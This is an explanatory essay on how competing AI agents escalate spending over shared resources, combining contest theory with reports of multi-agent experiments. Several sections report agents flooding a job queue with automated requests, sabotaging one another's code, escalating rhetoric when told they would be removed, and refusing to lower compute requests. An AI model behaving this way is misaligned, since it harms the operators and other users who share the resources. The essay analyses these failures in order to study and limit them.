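# Limiting unbounded resource escalation between competing AI agents

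## Escalation between agents and what it means for it to have no limit

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little human direction. When two agents need the same thing and spending more improves an agent's chance of getting it, each has a reason to respond to the other's spending by increasing its own. In escalation, one party raises its spending or force, the other raises its own in response, and so on. Agents can escalate by spending more money or computing time, sending more requests to a server, trying to lock each other out, or presenting more arguments to whoever decides. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists conflict as one of three ways in which groups of agents fail, alongside miscoordination and collusion, and includes destabilising dynamics among its risk factors.

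Software agents act faster than people and do not tire, but *Beyond the Sum* (2025) points out that people built most digital infrastructure for actors who work at human speed and need rest. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) notes that an operator can also copy or restart an agent, so one successful agent can work in many jobs at once. However, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) observe in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* that the computing power to run the copies may stay scarce.

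### One block of GPU time

Suppose two companies' agents both need the same overnight block of time on a cluster of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. The block is worth 100 credits to each company. The agent that has paid more in priority fees by midnight gets the block, but the cluster keeps both agents' fees, so an agent that pays 55 credits and loses gets no GPU time in return.

Each company here is an operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs an agent and sets its goal, tools and budget. The block is the prize, and the size of the prize is the value each side places on it. The arrangement is a contest, meaning that several parties spend resources to win a prize and do not get back what they spend. An ordinary auction is not a contest in this sense, because the losers pay nothing. An agent cannot recover the fees it has already paid, whether it continues or stops,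 so at every step it has to weigh only the cost of the next raise against the value of the whole block. Another raise can therefore look worthwhile long after the total spent has exceeded that value.

Real clusters usually allocate by price, quota or queue. The midnight rule is a simplification that makes the losses easy to count, but the scarcity is real. In April 2026, The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reported that an hour on one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost $4.08, up from $2.75 two months earlier, and that providers were introducing quotas and session limits for heavy users.

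Dissipation is the total resources that contestants use up competing for a prize, as a share of the prize's value. If one agent wins a prize worth 100 credits by spending 60, and the other stopped at 55, they have spent 115 credits between them and dissipation is 115 per cent. The winner is still 40 credits ahead, so it may regard the contest as a success, even though the pair is 15 credits behind. Economists call this ratio "rent dissipation", and *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines it as total effort relative to the prize.

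An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. In *Simultaneous All-Pay Auctions with Budget Constraints*, Liu, Qin and Wang (2025) work out the equilibria of a sealed version of the GPU contest, where both agents name a fee once, at the same moment, and both pay what they named. If each agent has a budget of 40 credits, the only equilibrium is for both to spend all 40 and for a coin toss to decide the winner. Each then expects a gain of 10, which is half the prize of 100 minus the 40 it spent. An agent that bid less would be certain to lose, and neither can bid more. Yet if both had bid a single credit, each would expect a gain of 49. They show that both agents spend their full budgets in equilibrium whenever the budgets are equal and smaller than half the prize.

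*Success functions in large contests* (2024) derives a model with quadratic effort costs in which equilibrium dissipation is below one for small prizes and exceeds one once the prize crosses a threshold. The second result is hard to reconcile with contestants being free to stay out. An agent that spends nothing loses nothing, so no agent that calculates correctly would accept an expected loss, and if no agent expects a loss, expected total spending cannot exceed the prize of 100. Spending on a single night can still exceed 100. But if total spending exceeds the prize on average, either the agents are miscalculating or something is keeping them in the contest.

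### What agents compete for

Compute is the most obvious resource for agents to escalate over. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a livestreamed experiment in which ten agents ran their jobs on one cluster of 64 GPUs. Each agent could hold up to 16 GPUs at a time, so four agents could fill the cluster. The agents waited in queues and lost jobs that the cluster was allowed to interrupt. They could not escalate far, because the platform charged every model call and GPU-hour to the agent's budget and stopped jobs that broke the limits.

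Agents also compete for other resources, such as a place in a queue. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed job queues for a system with finite bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that requested a slot thirty times a second. One run ended with 2.4 million job requests and 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job. Agents can also fight over software. When agents were told to rewrite one codebase in different languages, they began to sabotage each other.

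Agents can also escalate their attempts to influence whoever decides between them. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had language models debate one another after telling them that the loser would receive no benefits and would disappear from the platform. These models used puffery and an incendiary tone more often than models in an ordinary debate. A fair judge made this behaviour less frequent but left its pattern much the same. Because the stakes came from the instruction, the experiment is evidence about debaters who believe they are fighting for survival, and its results may not apply to milder contests. It still shows that agents can escalate their rhetoric without paying a fee.

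### What "unbounded" can mean

The word covers three different situations, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

Escalation has no limit in the weakest sense when the rules set no ceiling on spending, as when the GPU cluster accepts any fee. Some contests also have no fixed last round. In a tug-of-war, the agents fight a series of battles, and the block goes to whoever first leads by a set number of wins. Each win by the other side reduces the lead, so the series can in principle go on forever. Deng and colleagues prove that expected total spending in equilibrium still stays below the value of the prize, in this contest and in any other that can end after finitely many battles.

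Expected spending in the tug-of-war stays a fixed distance below the 100 credits even as the required lead grows without limit, because an agent that has fallen far behind stops trying and the leader then needs little effort to finish. Deng and colleagues also construct a rule that prevents this, in which the block goes to the first agent to win a set number of battles in a row. One defeat wipes out the whole lead, so no agent is ever hopelessly behind, and a long enough required streak can bring expected total spending arbitrarily close to 100 credits.

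Those results hold for players who calculate perfectly. In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) instead observed people, in 1,033 pairs of either two people or one person and a trained AI agent. Each pair played 30 rounds of a live auction for 100 points, modelled on the dollar auction, a classroom game in which both sides pay their final bids. The median pair closed at an average price of 50 points, which can already mean a joint outlay close to 100. But 14.2 per cent of pairs averaged more than 100, and 3.8 per cent averaged 200 or more. All pairs played under the same payment rule, so the lack of a ceiling made runaway bidding possible but not typical.

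**Persistence without a top.** Change the midnight rule so that both agents pay 10 credits a minute for as long as both stay in, and the block goes to whoever holds out longest. This is a war of attrition. Eriksson, Lindgren and Lundh, in *War of attrition with implicit time cost*, give its mixed equilibrium, the one in which each player draws its waiting time at random. With the winner's score set at 1, a consolation score k for the loser and a cost c per unit of time, the probability density of a planned waiting time x is

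p(x) = c/(1 − k) · e^(−cx/(1 − k)).

In the GPU case, the loser gets nothing (k = 0) and each minute costs a tenth of the prize (c = 0.1), so p(x) = 0.1 · e^(−0.1x).

An agent will choose its waiting time at random only if continuing for another moment and quitting now are equally good, and this condition determines the shape of the distribution of waiting times. Continuing costs 10 credits a minute, so for a prize of 100 credits to exactly offset that cost, the other agent must be quitting at a rate of one tenth per minute. Past fees can't be recovered, so the calculation is the same at every minute, and no minute is the last one worth paying for.

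So each agent is prepared to wait ten minutes on average. The contest ends when the first agent leaves, which takes five minutes on average. By then each has paid 50 credits, for a total of 100. In about one night in seven the contest lasts more than ten minutes, and each agent pays more than the block is worth. In just under 2 per cent of nights it lasts more than twenty minutes. The probability keeps falling for longer contests but never reaches zero, so there is no sure upper limit on the credits they spend, even though both agents are calculating correctly.

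The same game also has equilibria in which the agents spend much less. If one agent is set to wait at least ten minutes whatever happens, the other does best to leave at once, and neither spends anything. Eriksson and colleagues note that waiting forever is also an equilibrium when waiting costs nothing. An agent that can poll a server for free may be in that position, and it would then have no time limit and spend almost nothing.

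Now suppose that whenever one agent is behind, it raises its fee to 10 per cent above the other's. This rule does not depend on the block's value of 100 credits, so the fees keep growing until something outside the two agents stops them. Starting from one credit, the leading fee passes 100 credits at the 49th raise and 10,000 at the 97th, which takes a little over a minute and a half at one raise a second. Unlike agents in the war of attrition, these agents do not weigh the cost of continuing. Each raise causes the next, a pattern engineers call positive feedback.

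Resources are always finite, so agents' budgets may limit escalation even when the rules do not. Liu and colleagues show that in their sealed contest the highest fee anyone pays in equilibrium is the smallest of four numbers: the two agents' budgets and the values they each place on the prize. With budgets of 70 and 200 credits, the highest fee is 70. With budgets of 150 and 5,000, it is 100, because neither agent has a reason to pay more than the block is worth. In that contest, a budget larger than the value of the prize therefore restrains only agents that miscalculate.

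An agent with a finite budget cannot persist without limit. With 500 credits, it has to leave after fifty minutes. But under the formula, the probability of a longer wait is below 1 per cent, so a budget of this size should change little about how the two agents behave until their money is nearly gone.

Runaway growth can start even when budgets are finite, and continue until one agent has too little left for the next raise. Under the 10 per cent rule, two agents with 5,000 credits each would stop after 89 raises, having spent about 9,200 credits between them on a block worth 100. That limit is 92 times the value of the block, and it holds only if the operators do not top up the budgets.

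For practical purposes, escalation is unbounded when no rule, resource limit or judgment by the parties ends it at a known point. An agent's judgment can end escalation only if its decision to stop takes effect, and some agents have no way to stop by choice.

### One prize or a shared capacity

Only one of the two agents can use the GPU block tonight, whether they spend 2 credits or 200, and their spending determines which one. Crowding is a different problem, in which many agents draw on a capacity that could serve some of them at once.

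Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studies crowding among N agents that share a resource able to serve C of them. Examples include seven electric cars with two charging stations, and a hospital ward where monitors, pumps and ventilators share a wireless channel. In every round, each agent decides whether to try for access without knowing C or N, and each attempt uses battery or computing time. If no more than C agents try, those who tried gain a point and those who held back lose one. If more than C try, the system is overloaded and the scores are reversed.

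In Johnson's game, the damage comes from too many agents trying in the same round, not from agents outbidding each other, and an agent does well by staying away when the others try. If the seven cars took turns, two at a time, no attempt would be wasted. Taking turns with the GPU block would also save the fees, but one of the two companies would still go without it each night unless a second block were added, which would end the contest.

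The cluster in *RSI Arena* was a case of crowding, with room for only some of the ten agents at any moment. Anthropic's job queue was also a case of crowding, but it was partly a contest too. The agents might have shared the scarce slots, but each polled at high frequency to get its own jobs through, which led to a race in which they all sent more requests.

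## Contests in which losers pay too

How much the two companies spend on the GPU block depends on how the cluster picks the winner and what ends the contest. In the dollar auction and the war of attrition, spending can continue past any level. In the Tullock contest, where a fee buys a chance of winning, two rational agents stop at 25 credits each, even though they also forfeit their fees.

### The dollar auction, bid by bid

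Shubik (1971), in *The Dollar Auction game*, proposed selling a dollar bill to the highest bidder while making the losing bidder pay as well. He recommended playing it at a party with a large crowd, "when spirits are high" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game*, 2011). The GPU contest becomes a dollar auction if it closes when the agent that is behind declines to raise, rather than at midnight. Suppose fees go up in steps of 5 credits and each agent can see the other's fee.

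Agent A opens at 5 credits and agent B answers with 10. A can now stop and lose its 5 credits, or raise to 15 and come out 85 ahead if B then stops. Raising looks much better, so A raises. B is now behind and would lose 10 credits by stopping, so it makes the same comparison. Moving from 5 credits behind to 5 ahead always costs 10 more credits, and the block is always worth 100, so raising beats stopping by 90 credits at every step, provided the other agent stops next.

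| Fee of the agent behind | Leader's fee | Result of stopping | Result of raising, if the other agent then stops | Joint spending after the raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | −5 | +85 | 25 |
| 45 | 50 | −45 | +45 | 105 |
| 95 | 100 | −95 | −5 | 205 |
| 195 | 200 | −195 | −105 | 405 |

With the raise to 55, the two agents together have spent more than the block is worth, though one can still make a profit. With the raise to 105, neither can, and they are competing to lose less. At both points, raising still beats stopping by 90 credits. Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues report in *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction* that people in experiments more often than not pay considerably more than a dollar for the dollar. Ferraz and Houf's players bid less, with a median closing price of half the prize.

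The table leaves out the case where the other agent raises in turn, so that the first agent has spent 10 credits for nothing and is behind again. A raise is therefore worth making only if the other agent will stop in response at least one time in ten. The long dispute over whether escalation is rational is mostly about what each agent should expect the other to do at this point.

### One agent continues and the other stops

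In *On the Rationality of Escalation*, Lescanne and Perrinel (2018) studied a two-player dollar auction with no limit on the players' money or the number of rounds. They looked for subgame perfect equilibria, meaning plans that neither player could improve on alone from any position in the game, including positions the plans would never reach. They identified two. In one, Alice always raises and Bob always stops, and in the other, they swap roles.

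In such a pair, each plan is the best response to the other. If B will stop at its next turn regardless of what has happened so far, A should raise, because it gets a block worth 100 for 10 credits. B should stop if A will answer every raise, because spending another 10 credits would gain B nothing. This is true whether the fees are at 10 or 1,000. If the agents follow such a pair of plans from the start, the auction ends almost immediately and costs very little.

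Lescanne and Perrinel contrast this result with the view that rational players never bid, which they attribute to Shubik and to later work by O'Neill, Leininger and Gintis. They show that "both always stop" is not an equilibrium of any kind, because an agent that knows its rival will stop at the first opportunity does better by bidding and getting the block for 5 credits. Lescanne and Perrinel had believed the opposite themselves until they could not get their proof through Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

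They argue that earlier authors cut the game off at some last round, reasoned backwards from it, and assumed that the answer would still hold in the endless game. Lescanne (2011), in *Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games*, gives a simpler game in which this shortcut clearly fails. Two players take turns to leave or continue, and whoever leaves gets 0 while the other gets 1. If the game is cut off after a fixed number of turns, the player with the last turn can secure the 1 by always continuing. Making the game longer does not help, because each added turn changes which player that is.

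The criticism of earlier work is partly unfair. According to Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues, O'Neill found that when both players have finite budgets, the first player makes one carefully sized bid and the other passes. This is close to Lescanne and Perrinel's own pair of roles. Leininger later found equilibria with escalation when players randomise, and Demange found that escalation can be part of the only stable equilibrium when players are unsure of each other's strength.

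### When both agents continue

The rules don't determine which agent continues and which stops, so each of the two GPU agents may decide that it is the one that continues. Each then keeps raising, which would be correct if its rival were about to stop, but neither is. Both agents are following their part of an equilibrium, but the two parts come from different equilibria. Lescanne and Perrinel nonetheless call the resulting escalation rational, because at every step continuing and stopping are each the first move of some subgame perfect equilibrium.

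*Bubbles are rational* (Lescanne, 2018) uses as an example the libel case that McDonald's brought against the English activists Helen Steel and David Morris. The company expected its lawyers and money to frighten off the five people who had handed out a critical leaflet. This worked on three of them, but Steel and Morris fought the case for ten years. The judge ruled mostly in the company's favour. By one estimate the case cost McDonald's £10 million, while the activists spent £30,000.

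"Rational" has a narrow sense in this argument. An agent that keeps raising must believe at every turn that its rival is about to stop for good, even when the rival has just proved it wrong. Lescanne accepts that the players in his account have no memory and learn nothing from the past. His argument also assumes that the players believe resources are endless.

An agent that learns from its opponent's behavior will stop sooner. Suppose A first treats every possible rate of stopping for B as equally likely. After B has answered n times in a row, Bayes' rule puts the chance that B stops next at 1/(n + 2). After nine answers that chance is one in eleven, below the one in ten needed to justify a raise, so A stops. Learning alone would end this contest with the fees at 85 and 90, but the pair would still have spent 175 credits on a block worth 100.

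### Escalation without a mistake

There is also an equilibrium in which the agents escalate and neither is wrong about the other. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, have the bidder who is behind decide at random, raising with probability

1 − 2δ/v,

where δ is the size of a step and v is the value of the prize. With 5-credit steps and a prize of 100, the probability is 0.9. The agent that is behind therefore stops one time in ten, which is exactly the rate at which a raise breaks even. Neither agent expects to gain or lose by raising, so neither has a reason to abandon the random rule. Once both have paid something, nine more raises follow on average, at a cost of 90 credits.

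The fight starts only if B challenges A's opening fee of 5 credits. If B never does, A gets the block for 5. Ødegaard and Zheng show that an equilibrium exists for every probability of a challenge from zero up to a limit, which is 95 per cent with these numbers. Expected joint spending can therefore be anything from 5 to 100 credits under the same rules. Shubik had conjectured that expected spending could exceed the value of the prize, but Ødegaard and Zheng prove that it cannot. Even so, when expected spending is 100 credits, A and B together spend more than 200 on about one night in eight.

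They suggest that escalation in experiments may be a failure of coordination. There are many equilibria, some nearly free and some ruinous, and the bidders have no way of settling on a cheap one. This explanation requires no psychology. It can account for a pair that sometimes overshoots, but it does not easily explain the 3.8 per cent of Ferraz and Houf's pairs whose closing prices averaged 200 or more. In the random equilibrium, a very long fight is bad luck, which would almost never produce so high an average over 30 rounds, so something else must have kept those pairs bidding.

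A third bidder can make the contest less destructive. Ødegaard and Zheng find equilibria in which whichever bidder is in last place outbids both of the others, as long as its distance from the leader is below a threshold. Once the gap is too wide, the last-place bidder gives up, and the other two stop as well. All three bidders can expect to come out ahead, whereas two bidders in the random fight expect only to break even.

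### The war of attrition

The biologist John Maynard Smith devised the war of attrition as a model of conflicts between animals, and Bishop and Cannings worked out the random strategy that evolution would keep stable in it. The waiting-time formula from Eriksson and colleagues takes its simplest form when x stands for the number of credits an agent is prepared to pay before it leaves, and V for the value of the prize:

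p(x) = (1/V) · e^(−x/V).

A fixed limit could not replace this random one. If B knew that A would leave at 60 credits, B would stay until 61, and A would then do better to leave at once or to outlast B.

To derive the formula, let S(x) be the probability that B is still in the contest after each agent has paid x. The chance that B leaves during the next small payment dx, given that it has stayed so far, is p(x)dx/S(x). A is indifferent between paying dx and leaving when the expected gain equals the cost, so

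V · p(x)/S(x) = 1.

Since p(x) is the rate at which S(x) falls, this means S′(x) = −S(x)/V. B is certainly in the contest at the start, so S(0) = 1, and the solution is S(x) = e^(−x/V). Differentiating this and reversing the sign gives the density above.

The cost of the contest follows from the same function. Both agents pay until the first one leaves, and the probability that both are still in at x is S(x)², or e^(−2x/V). Each agent's average payment is the area under that curve:

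∫₀^∞ e^(−2x/V) dx = V/2.

For the GPU block, this gives an average payment of 50 credits per agent, so the two agents together spend the full value of the prize. The probability that both pay more than the block is worth is e^(−2x/V) at x = V, which is e^(−2), or about 13.5 per cent (roughly one night in seven). These figures assume that each agent learns of the other's exit at once. Any delay adds to what the winner pays.

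When the agents value the block differently, the one that values it more gives up sooner in equilibrium, which is odd. Suppose the block is worth 100 credits to A and 50 to B, and both agents know it. For A to be indifferent between staying and leaving, B must leave at a rate of one per 100 credits paid. For B to be indifferent, A must leave at a rate of one per 50. B therefore wins two nights out of three, so the spending does not steer the block to the company with the better use for it. Each agent pays about 33 credits on average, and their joint spending again equals the average value of the block to whichever of them gets it. Because this result requires both agents to be exactly indifferent at every moment, a demanding assumption, it is safer to read it as a property of the equilibrium than as a forecast.

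Ødegaard and Zheng have a different reservation about the model. In standard versions, each player decides at the outset when to quit and keeps to that decision. In a dollar auction, a bidder that planned to stop at 60 may well change its mind when it gets there, because one more small raise would put it in front.

### Paying for a chance to win

The cluster could instead allocate the block by lottery. Each agent pays a single fee, which it does not get back if it loses, and its chance of getting the block equals its share of all the fees. An agent that pays 30 credits against a rival's 10 has a 75% chance of getting the block each night. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock.

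An agent that pays x, when the others pay Y between them, expects to gain

V · x/(x + Y) − x.

One more credit increases the first term by V · Y/(x + Y)², and the agent should go on adding credits until that increase is down to 1. If n identical agents all do this, Y equals (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives

x = (n − 1)V/n².

Two agents therefore pay 25 credits each, and each comes out 25 ahead on average. If one of them raised its fee to 26, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to 50.98 per cent, which is worth 0.98 credits but costs 1. Ten agents pay 9 credits each, or 90 in total, and each expects to gain 1 credit. With n agents, total spending is (n − 1)/n of the prize, so it approaches 100 credits as more agents join but never reaches it.

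In the Tullock contest, spending stays bounded because the best response to a heavy spender is to spend less. If a rival pays a fee of y credits, an agent's best response is to pay √(100y) − y credits. This is 16 credits against a fee of 4, 25 against 25, 16 against 64, and nothing against 100, and it is never more than 25. In the dollar auction, by contrast, an agent that expects its rival to give way has a reason to top any fee.

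Agents spend more when the draw favours the bigger spender more strongly. Suppose each agent's chance of winning is proportional to its fee raised to a power r, so that with r = 2 an agent paying twice as much is four times as likely to win. Repeating the calculation for two agents gives a fee of rV/4 each. At r = 2 they pay 50 each, which together equals the full value of the prize. Above r = 2, each would be paying more than a half-chance of the block is worth and would rather drop out, so there is no equilibrium with fixed, equal fees. As r grows further, the draw approaches a contest in which the higher fee always wins.

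### Which rules remove the limit

All these contests have nonrefundable fees, including the one that stops at 25 credits, so the fees cannot fully explain the escalation. One way to find the other causes is to change the dollar auction one rule at a time.

If the loser pays nothing, the game is an ordinary ascending auction. It still has no fixed last round, and the whole prize goes to the last remaining bidder, but an agent can stop without paying, so it has no reason to bid above 100 credits. If the loser pays but the agents name their fees only once, the game is the sealed contest that Liu and colleagues analysed, in which nobody pays more than 100 credits in equilibrium.

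The remaining change is to keep the contest open-ended and still make losers forfeit what they paid, but to award the block by a lottery in which paying more raises an agent's chance of winning. Once both agents have paid 25 credits, one more credit buys an increase in that chance worth exactly one credit, and once both have paid 50, it buys an increase worth only half a credit. Neither agent then has a reason to add more, however much it has already lost.

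Total spending in a single contest has no ceiling when the rules combine all three features: fees are not refunded, there is no last round, and the whole prize goes to the last agent remaining. At any level of spending, a small extra payment can then determine who gets the full 100 credits. In equilibrium, however, the expected total spending still does not exceed the value of the prize.

### Spite and relative position

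Even that bound on the average assumes agents that care only about their own credits. Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, in *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players*, give each player a spite coefficient α between 0 and 1. The player then maximises

u = (1 − α) · (own profit) − α · (rival's profit).

At α = 0 this is ordinary self-interest, and at α = 1 the player wants only to make the other lose money.

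Spite makes an agent willing to pay more for the same block. Getting the block counts for 100(1 − α) and keeping it from the rival counts for 100α, so winning is always worth 100 in total. But the agent weights each credit it spends by only 1 − α, so a raise that would win the block is worth making as long as it costs less than 100/(1 − α) credits. This limit is 100 credits for an agent without spite, 200 at α = ½, and 1,000 at α = 0.9.

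An agent can have α = ½ without any malice. If its operator scores it only on how far it finishes ahead of the other company's agent, its goal is to maximize the difference between the two profits, and the formula at α = ½ is half that difference. When both agents spend one more credit, the difference stays the same, so the waste doesn't lower the agent's score. For any α, one more credit spent by each side changes u by 2α − 1. This is a loss when α is below one half and a gain when α is above it, which is why Waniek and colleagues treat the two cases separately.

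When two players with equal budgets both have a spite coefficient of one half or more, each does best to keep outbidding the other by the smallest possible step until they are within the prize's value of their budgets. Then one of them bids its whole budget. Two GPU agents with 500 credits each would finish at 500 and 400, having spent 900 credits on a block worth 100. Two players below one half usually stop after a single bid. When one player is below one half and the other above it, the milder player mostly stays out and the other takes the prize for the minimum bid, so spite that both sides know about can keep spending very low.

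Losses are far larger when one side does not suspect the other of spite. In their earlier paper, Waniek and colleagues work through an example in which bidder A follows O'Neill's strategy for profit-seeking players and bidder B wants only to inflict losses. Each has 500 credits, and fees are in whole credits. A opens at 5 and B bids 6. A jumps to 104, because paying 99 more credits for a block worth 100 still leaves a profit of one credit, and a profit-seeking rival would not find it worth answering. B bids 105. A goes to 203, then 302, then 401, and B bids one credit more each time until the last, when it bids its whole 500 and takes the block. A has paid 401 credits for nothing, although each jump would have left it one credit better off than quitting if B had not answered. B has a net loss of 400 credits but, because it wanted only to inflict losses, has done as well as it could.

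A malicious bidder can do more damage with less money. If B had only 400 credits, A would know it could outlast B and would end up paying 401 to win a block worth 100, a loss of 301. If B is richer than A, A gives up after losing 99.

These are theorems about two bidders with fixed strategies. Waniek and colleagues claim only that meanness could explain some of the escalation in real dollar auctions, and Ødegaard and Zheng's failure of coordination could also explain some of it. In principle, an experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by convincing a bidder that its rival will never stop. A bidder that had expected its rival to give way would then quit, while a mean bidder, with α above one half, would continue.

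Spite can make bidding more aggressive even when losers pay nothing. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (2025) reviews earlier models of ordinary auctions and reports this tendency in them. In one format, the second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. A spiteful bidder that expects to lose can therefore push up the winner's price at no cost to itself, unless it bids too high and wins.

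## Automatic reactions and crowding around shared resources

Even a spiteful agent weighs the extra resources it would commit against what they would achieve, but many programs don't. They respond to another program's last move with a fixed rule, or repeat a request until it succeeds, so their resource use can grow without anyone having decided that it should.

### Richardson's reaction loop

In the 1930s, Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker, modelled how two rival nations arm in response to each other. He described his equations as showing what people would do if they did not stop to think, so they suit simple software well. Let x and y be the rates at which agents A and B spend, in credits a minute. Then

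dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h.

The coefficient k measures how strongly A reacts to B's spending, and l measures how strongly B reacts to A's. The coefficients a and b measure how strongly the burden of each agent's current spending restrains further increases. The constants g and h, which Richardson called grievances, represent each agent's tendency to spend even when its rival spends nothing. The equations do not include the value of the prize.

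If B's rate stays fixed, A's rate settles where ax = ky + g, so one extra credit from B eventually adds k/a credits to A's rate. In the same way, one extra credit from A adds l/b to B's. A full trip round the loop multiplies any increase by kl/(ab). The increase dies away only if this number is below 1, so spending settles only if ab exceeds kl. Setting both derivatives to zero gives the levels where it settles:

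x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl), y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl).

Suppose a and b are both 1, and g and h are both 5. If the reaction coefficients k and l are both 0.5, each agent settles at 10 credits a minute. If they are 0.9, each settles at 50. If they are 1.1, kl is 1.21, which is greater than ab, so the agents never settle. If both start from zero, each would be spending about 20,000 credits a minute after an hour.

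Whether spending escalates can also depend on where it starts. If the reaction coefficients stay at 1.1 but g and h are −5, so that each agent would rather cut back, spending falls to zero when both agents start below 50 credits a minute and grows without limit when both start above it.

### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen found two Amazon sellers offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, for $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. He tracked the prices on his blog and worked out each seller's rule. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook, which then set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper, and that bordeebook did not own a copy and charged enough to buy one if someone ordered it.

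Each rule is harmless against a competitor with a fixed price, and profnath's even undercuts. Together they multiply the price every day by

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684.

After n days the price is therefore 1.2684ⁿ times its starting value, so it grows without limit. Eisen's records fit this formula. Ten daily rounds multiply a price by 10.78, which would take bordeebook's $2,198,177.95 on 8 April to about $23.7 million on 18 April, and Eisen recorded $23,698,655.93 that day. At this rate, a $100 book would reach that price in 52 days.

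The multipliers 0.9983 and 1.270589 correspond to k/a and l/b in Richardson's model, with the grievance terms set to zero. If their product had been below 1, both prices would have fallen towards zero, which would not have been a good result either. On 19 April profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, still 1.27 times as much. Posting a price is free for a seller, so the loop wasted few resources. Applying the same two rules to fees in the GPU contest would have used up real credits at every step.

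### Requests that cost almost nothing

In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, the competing agents left polling to background programs, which could keep sending requests without further decisions from the agents. One run produced 2.4 million requests, which a single program would need about 22 hours to send at thirty requests a second.

The lottery formula from the Tullock contest suggests why cheap requests are a problem. If a slot worth 100 credits goes to a randomly chosen request, two competing agents would each spend 25 credits on requests. Each sends 25 requests if a request costs one credit, and 25,000 if it costs a thousandth of a credit. As the cost approaches zero, the number of requests and the load on the server grow without limit, even though each agent still spends only 25 credits.

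Anthropic gives the totals for one run, so they show how bad the flooding can get but not how bad it usually is. It suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on a protocol, but expects the forum's success to depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the underlying model collaborates.

### The race for compute

Requests can also get larger. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had five agents share a server with 20 teraflops of computing power. The agents provided image, text, video, code and voice services, and each scored better with more compute. In each of five rounds, an agent could request 2 to 8 teraflops. If the requests totalled 20 or less, every agent got what it requested. If the total T was higher, the server multiplied every request by (20/T)².

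The squared term destroys capacity. When all five agents ask for 8, the total is 40, each receives 2, and half of the server's power goes unused. If each had asked for 4, each would have received 4. But no agent can improve its own allocation by holding back, as the formula shows:

| One agent requests | The other four each request | The one receives | The others each receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
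| 8 | 4 | 5.56 | 2.78 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.23 | 2.47 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

An agent's allocation rises with its request as long as it requests less than the other four combined. Those four must request at least 8 in total, and no agent may request more than 8, so requesting the maximum always gets an agent the most compute. An agent that cares only about its own score has no reason to calculate what the others will do.

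Huang and colleagues tried to prevent the slowdown by changing the agents' instructions. One version put task quality first and avoiding the slowdown second, another reversed the order, and a third gave both goals without ranking them. The server was more efficient under the second and third versions than under the first, but none of the three avoided the slowdown. Although the agents received a report of the allocations and the loss after every round, some still refused to reduce their requests and relied on others to do it.

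Huang and colleagues conclude that such systems may need better coordination mechanisms or hard limits, and the table supports them, because the reward for over-requesting is built into the server's rule. Their evidence on the instructions themselves is thinner: three repetitions of five rounds. (They tested fees for priority in a separate experiment.)

### How much capacity there is per agent

In Johnson's game, where seven cars might share two charging stations, an agent chooses only whether to try for a place, whereas in the race for compute it chose how much to ask for. A natural benchmark is a population of N agents that each try independently with probability C/N, where C is the number of places, so that average demand equals capacity. With seven agents, demand exceeds capacity in about 32 per cent of rounds if there are two places and about 36 per cent if there are five.

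Johnson compared this benchmark with populations of seven small language models, each with 124 to 410 million parameters, at every capacity from one to six. Each model forecast the next round's demand from recent figures, and a setting determined how far the agent followed the forecast or acted against it. In the more sophisticated populations, the models differed from one another and the agents adjusted their settings after wins and losses. In the most sophisticated population, agents also sensed one another and joined others with similar settings in groups that Johnson calls tribes.

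When there was room for fewer than about half the agents, the coin-flippers overloaded the system least. With one place for seven agents, the tribal population overloaded it in 91.5 per cent of rounds, against about 26 per cent for coin-flippers. When there was room for more than about 60 per cent of the agents, the populations of diverse, learning models had almost no overloads, far fewer than the coin-flippers. Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents, when there was room for about half of them.

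The number of agents seeking access mostly explains the result. The seven agents usually split into two opposed tribes of three and one loner, and around three or four agents tried for access even when there was room for more. That many will overload one or two places but fit easily into five. When places were scarce, tribes helped by stopping all seven agents from moving together. In one such setting, they cut overload by about 12 percentage points compared with similar agents that could not form tribes. When there was plenty of room, tribes made overload slightly worse.

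Johnson's advice that a city with seven cars and two stations run identical cheap software goes further than his comparison supports. The population that wins under scarcity is a calculation in which every agent flips a coin already set to C/N, the capacity divided by the number of agents. The other agents did not know either number. Cheap software would do as well only if someone first told it the capacity and the number of cars.

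Some agents had high win rates even though the system failed. At a capacity of one, forecast-followers won 84.2 per cent of rounds. But staying away from an overloaded resource also counts as a win, so an agent that never tried to charge would have won 91.5 per cent of those rounds and ended with an empty battery.

### Larger models in the same game

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, put commercial models into groups of three or four and told them the capacity and the number of agents. With four agents and two places, smaller models overloaded the system in 53.8 per cent of rounds and larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 72.5 per cent. If each agent had decided by flipping a fair coin, the system would be overloaded in 5 of the 16 possible outcomes, or 31.25 per cent.

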